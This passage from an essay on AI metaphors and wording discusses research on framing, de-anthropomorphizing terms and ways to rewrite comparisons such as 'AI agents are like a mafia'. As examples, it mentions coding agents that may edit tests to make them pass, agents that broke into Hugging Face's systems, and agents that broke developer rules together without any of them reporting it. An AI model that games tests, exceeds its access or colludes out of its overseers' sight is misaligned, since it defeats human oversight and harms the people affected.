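None of these three sets of experiments tested a comparison to an animal. The tiger cub combines a claim (that AI may turn dangerous as it grows) with a vivid picture, so the experiment at the start of this section would still be worth running. Based on the results so far, I expect people would react mostly to the warning and the tiger would add little. But a tiger cub is far more memorable than a changed verb, so I could easily be wrong.

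A fair test would also be hard to design. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that replacing "beast" with "problem" removes the metaphor but also makes the wording less vivid and alarming. A plain sentence about AI wanting to kill people would likewise be hard to match to the tiger comparison in vividness and alarm.

### The metaphors people choose themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the comparison, but they can also ask people for their own. Cheng and colleagues collected over 12,000 metaphors from Americans for *From Tools to Thieves* (2025) because people often struggle to put their attitudes toward a new technology into words. Someone who can't say exactly what bothers them about AI may still be able to compare it to a thief.

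Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied what people write and say about AI without being asked for a metaphor. They used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed 57 people who work in AI, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. They identified three main debates: whether developers should build in expert rules or let abilities emerge from data and computing power, whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. One participant dismissed the "coworker thing" as "more a marketing ploy", while another wondered about giving a child an AI "invisible friend" to study with through 12 years of school.

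The interviews also give a reason to be careful about inferring people's beliefs from their words. One participant had told their family "I just sell data" to make the job understandable, not to explain what AI is. People choose comparisons partly for their audience, so a person might call AI a tool at work and a monster over dinner without having changed their mind. The interviewees were also English speakers recruited through professional events on LinkedIn, so they may not represent the industry, let alone the public.

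Suppose a survey finds that people who call AI a friend trust it more than people who don't. The metaphor may create the trust, people may call AI a friend because they already trust it, or something else may lead to both. The following invented numbers show how regular use could lead to both.

| | Regular users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Call AI a friend | 60% | 20% |
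| Trust AI, whatever they call it | 70% | 30% |

Within each column, the metaphor makes no difference to trust. Yet overall, of the 800 people who call AI a friend, 480 (60%) trust it, and of the 1,200 who don't, 520 (43%) trust it. The survey would show a gap of 17 percentage points even though the metaphor had no effect on anyone.

The researchers could remove this gap by comparing regular users only with other regular users. But they can do this only for causes they have thought of and measured, while random assignment also balances the groups on other causes, apart from chance differences. Even an experiment tests something slightly different, because being told that AI is a companion may not affect people the same way as coming to the idea themselves.

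Surveys and text collections can still show which comparisons are common and how they change over time, so they help researchers choose which to test. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure the frames' effects.

### Whether the effects last

All the experiments described here measured people's answers in the same session as the text or video. Chen's second experiment came nine months after the first but used different people, so it shows that the companion video still worked on new viewers. Nobody checked whether the original viewers had kept their higher ratings. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a comparison changes what people expect of AI a month later, or how they vote.

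People hear some comparisons very often, and repetition could make a small effect larger. It could also do little if people stop noticing a familiar phrase or hear the opposite comparison just as often. Someone who reads that AI is like a tiger cub may read the next day that it is only a tool. We can't learn which of these happens from an experiment in which each person sees one message once.

To find out whether a comparison's effects last, researchers would have to contact the same people again. This is expensive because the effects probably fade, and smaller effects take more people to detect. A difference of 0.28 standard deviations, like the one in perceived threat in Pauketat's first experiment, takes about 200 people per group to detect. If half of that difference remained after a month, researchers would need about 800 per group, plus extra recruits to allow for dropouts.

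## Using and answering comparisons in public

Suppose a columnist has 800 words to explain why AI agents worry her. She can leave comparisons out, offer two that support opposite conclusions, or use one and say where it stops applying.

### Give them up, pair them or limit them

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, mostly favors leaving comparisons out. He accepts those that explain a concept or convey how someone feels. But he thinks comparisons used as arguments tend to give readers a detailed and false picture of future AI, even when the speaker never meant to describe one. He wants specific claims about AI instead. The columnist might replace "AI companies are raising a tiger cub" with the claim that developers can't yet tell how a model will behave once it is much more capable.

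That sentence is easier to dispute, because a critic can name a method for finding out, but it is also easier to forget. One commenter, Chris Leong, replied that few people think easily in the abstract and most need something concrete. He called giving up comparisons a losing strategy.

Another commenter, David Manheim, doubted that Barnett had an alternative to analogy. Barnett expected AI systems to gradually become part of human society, and had called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" relies on a picture of moving in a straight line, and that Barnett hadn't shown why this predicts AI better than a comparison with other minds does. He called the extrapolation "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and said that readers at least know what the argument is when the analogy is open.

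Manheim is right that any extrapolation assumes the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter. But a writer can state a trend precisely enough to be proved wrong. If she writes that a test score has risen by 10 points a year and will be 20 points higher in two years, anyone can check. Barnett's description had no such numbers, so the objection applies to it, but not to extrapolation in general.

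Leong himself proposes that writers, at least in longer texts, pair the comparison they favor with a plausible rival, then explain why theirs is better or where AI lies between the two. He thought the interview in which Ajeya Cotra compared AI to a chimpanzee was a fairly good example. The host, Rob Wiblin, raised the rival idea that AI is a tool people designed, and Cotra suggested Google Maps as an example of such a tool. She said people wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, which isn't how developers produce AI systems. Barnett objected that Google Maps was a weak rival because well-informed optimists such as Robin Hanson and Quintin Pope don't think of AI that way, and Leong responded that lots of people do.

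A writer should discuss the comparison her readers already have in mind if she wants to correct a common belief, but to test her own comparison she needs the rival that an informed opponent would choose. Cotra's answer works against the comparison to Google Maps but not against Barnett's comparison to a golden retriever, since nobody wrote a dog's behavior in code either.

Pairing two comparisons takes space and can suggest that the truth lies between them when both are wrong. A single comparison with a stated limit is shorter, so it suits an interview. But other people may repeat the comparison and drop the limit, as a headline did when it left out Hinton's word "emotionally". Putting the comparison and its limit in one sentence makes the limit harder to drop. The writer can also choose a trivial limit, such as "of course, AI has no stripes", which leaves her conclusion untouched. She should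 state the difference that would most change the conclusion.

A law or a technical report can do without the comparison, because it usually has room to state the specific claim and its readers will usually follow it.

### "Wants", "knows" and "decides"

A writer who avoids comparing AI to tigers or gangs may still write that a model "wants" something, which implicitly compares it to a person. Even ordinary grammar can do this, as in Freire and colleagues' example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker.

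In a 2026 paper, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender sorted such wording into eight categories. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists the categories and many of the replacements they suggest.

| Category | Example | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer (something that thinks) | "image recognition" | "image labeling" |
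| Products of cognition | "chatbots are good at…" | "chatbots are good for…" |
| Emotion | "struggling", "caring" | None; leave it out |
| Communication | "answer" | "output" |
| Agent | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Human role | "tutor", "assistant" | Describe a tool that people use |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

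"Knows" and "decides" belong in the first row. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), an earlier study, lists "know", "believe" and "decide" as verbs that describe an algorithm as a cognizer.

Some of these replacements are clear improvements. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as the original and names the people who acted. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, recommend asking who is using a model and what for. But this approach fails when an agent does something nobody asked for. "OpenAI used agents to break into Hugging Face" would be false, whereas "OpenAI ran agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems" is true and still names the company. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like terms in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. Hou's experiment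 found no such shift in how readers divided responsibility, so accuracy is the better reason to name the company.

Other replacements lose information. *Metaphors for AI* reports that Inie, Zukerman and Bender would change "the model learns" to "the algorithm performs calculations". This is true of every computer program, and it omits that the model got better with training. "Training reduced the model's errors" conveys the improvement without a human verb.

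### Technical terms in public debate

Researchers often answer such criticism by saying that they define their terms. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, reply that the public hears the terms without the definitions. "Reasoning", for example, has a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. The public assumes the everyday meaning, and a speaker who is challenged can retreat to the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting".

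One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain of thought", a method in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. The text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but the title, which many more people will read, states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

The word "alignment" may matter more for policy. To a legislator, an aligned model sounds like one that shares human values, but a developer may mean that it scores well on a measure of which answers people prefer. A writer who calls a model aligned should therefore say which test it passed.

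LaCroix and colleagues say that ambiguity can be "strategic" in their sense even if no speaker intends to deceive anyone. But their own term, "glosslighting", has the problem they describe. It sounds like "gaslighting", which in everyday use means deliberate manipulation, so readers are likely to hear an accusation of intentional deception, even though the definition doesn't require intent.

### The case for mental verbs

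The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess program expects it to move its queen out of danger because it "wants" to keep the queen. That prediction is usually right, and nobody could make it in time by following the program's millions of calculations.

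If we say that a coding agent is trying to make the tests pass, readers can predict that it may edit the tests if it can't fix the program. A description in terms of weights and probabilities would fill pages, and few readers could predict anything from it. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent has goals in the full human sense.

Bender and Inie quote a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he needs to show. McDermott wrote that the programmer should rename it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. A writer can test a verb the same way, by crossing it out and asking which observations remain.

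The word "wants" should be backed by observations of a system pursuing the same result in different ways. One attempt isn't enough, but if an agent tries a second and a third way around an obstacle, "it wants to finish the task" is a fair summary. Adding "during this run" keeps readers from assuming a lasting ambition.

The word "knows" leads readers to expect reliability. If they read that "the model knows the dose," they will expect it to be right however a nurse words the question. A writer should have seen the model do this before using the verb. If the writer has seen only one correct answer, "the model gave the correct dose" is accurate.

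"Decides" is accurate enough for an AI agent choosing its next step. It misleads in "the system decided to refuse her loan", because the bank chose to use the system and set the minimum score for a loan. "The bank refused her loan because of the system's score" is better.

### Rewriting "AI agents are like a mafia"

A writer who says this might mean that agents cooperate in secret, that they threaten one another, or that nobody can break up their groups. Each claim needs different evidence, so she has to pick one. Suppose she is thinking of the July 2026 incident and means that agents can break their developer's rules together without the developer noticing in time.

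She then needs the mechanism. A mafia escapes notice partly because its members help one another and none of them informs the police. The same was true of the agents in July. The main difference is the reason for the silence, and it affects the conclusion, since an instruction to report might work on agents and would be useless with mafiosi. The rewritten version could read:

AI agents can break rules together without their developer noticing, partly because, like members of a mafia, they help one another and none reports the others. Mafiosi keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, but agents may do so only because nobody told them to report violations. The comparison is a reason to monitor agents' messages, but it isn't evidence that agents are loyal to one another or would punish an informer.

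This is more than ten times as long as the original, so on the radio she could say, "Like mafiosi, AI agents can break rules together without any of them telling the authorities, but with agents we may be able to fix that by instructing them to report." She may also find that she no longer needs the mafia comparison, because she can make most of her point with the facts about the agents.

If she meant that agents threaten one another, she would need a new argument, with evidence that a threat can change what an agent does.

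### Rewriting "AI is just a tool"

This sentence is as vague as the last one, though it sounds more serious. It may mean that people are responsible for what AI does, that AI has no feelings, or that AI will do only what its users want. People often argue for the first meaning and then draw conclusions that depend on the third.

The first has good support. *Metaphors for AI* describes a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, which argues that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the humans who should keep it. Calling it a "tool" leaves responsibility with the radiologist, but draws attention away from whoever built the system. For this reason, Glessmer has decided to say "AI products", since companies sell them for profit. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, also insist that generative AI systems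 are products and not people.

The mechanism behind the third meaning is that a hammer moves only as its user moves it, so the user's intentions explain nearly everything it does. AI systems share part of this, since people build them, start them and choose their tasks. The main difference is that an agent selects its own steps, using behavior that developers trained into it and did not write out. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy while humans set its objectives and limits. "Just" is the word that rules this out. A rewrite could read:

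> AI is a tool in the sense that people build it, choose what to use it for and should answer for the results. But unlike a hammer, which moves only as its user moves it, an AI agent chooses its own steps and may take some that nobody wanted. The comparison is a reason to hold companies and users responsible, but not to expect that AI will do only what they intend.

A reader could accept both rewrites, even though the two original sentences sound like opposite sides of a debate. The rewrites lead to much the same advice, that whoever runs the agents should watch what the agents do.

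### Answering someone else's comparison

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a typical argument that a reader might meet at a public meeting. AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. The argument has the form

*B* ⇒ *C*, *A* ~ *B*, so *A* ⇒ *C*

where *B* is cigarettes, *C* is regulation, *A* is AI, and ~ means "is similar enough in the relevant ways".

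A good reply begins by asking what the comparison is meant to show. Someone who says AI should be regulated like cigarettes may want all the same measures, including taxes, health warnings, age limits and advertising bans, or may only want to establish that a government can restrict a popular product. In the second case, the comparison is sound and needs no rebuttal.

Suppose the speaker wants a heavy tax to reduce use. The next step is to grant the parts of the comparison that hold. For example, in both cases a company can profit from a product while other people bear some of the harm. Granting this is fair, and it shows the speaker that the reply will address the argument they made.

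Cigarettes are harmful in ordinary use, so almost any reduction in smoking improves health. AI has both harmful and beneficial uses, and a general tax would reduce both. This difference bears directly on the tax. AI also produces no smoke, but that is irrelevant to the tax, and mentioning it would only annoy people.

When someone compares AI to cigarettes, responding with another comparison, such as vaccines, can show that cigarettes weren't the only choice. It is best to do this once and then discuss which features of AI matter, because two people can trade comparisons for a long time without learning anything about AI.

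Sometimes the best way to answer a metaphor is to follow its implications. One headline reported a warning that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. According to *Metaphors for AI*, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe responded by asking whether we shouldn't move to a different path. His question exposes the assumption that the route itself is fine, but it doesn't show that the safeguards people call guardrails are useless.

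Barnett complains that people who worry about AI readily criticize the Google Maps comparison but don't examine their own comparisons as strictly. Anyone can make this mistake. Before replying "but AI isn't a gorilla", a person can check whether they would accept "but AI isn't a hammer" as an answer to a comparison they like, since neither reply names a relevant difference.

Refuting a comparison doesn't refute its conclusion. Suppose a listener gave the proposed AI tax a 40% chance of being a good idea, and the cigarette comparison raised this to 60% (the numbers are invented). If she then learns that the comparison is worthless, she should go back to 40%, not to zero. She might go slightly lower if the speaker had every reason to give the best argument available and chose this one. But people at public meetings often say the first thing that comes to mind, and there may be a much stronger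 case for the tax that nobody in the room has made.
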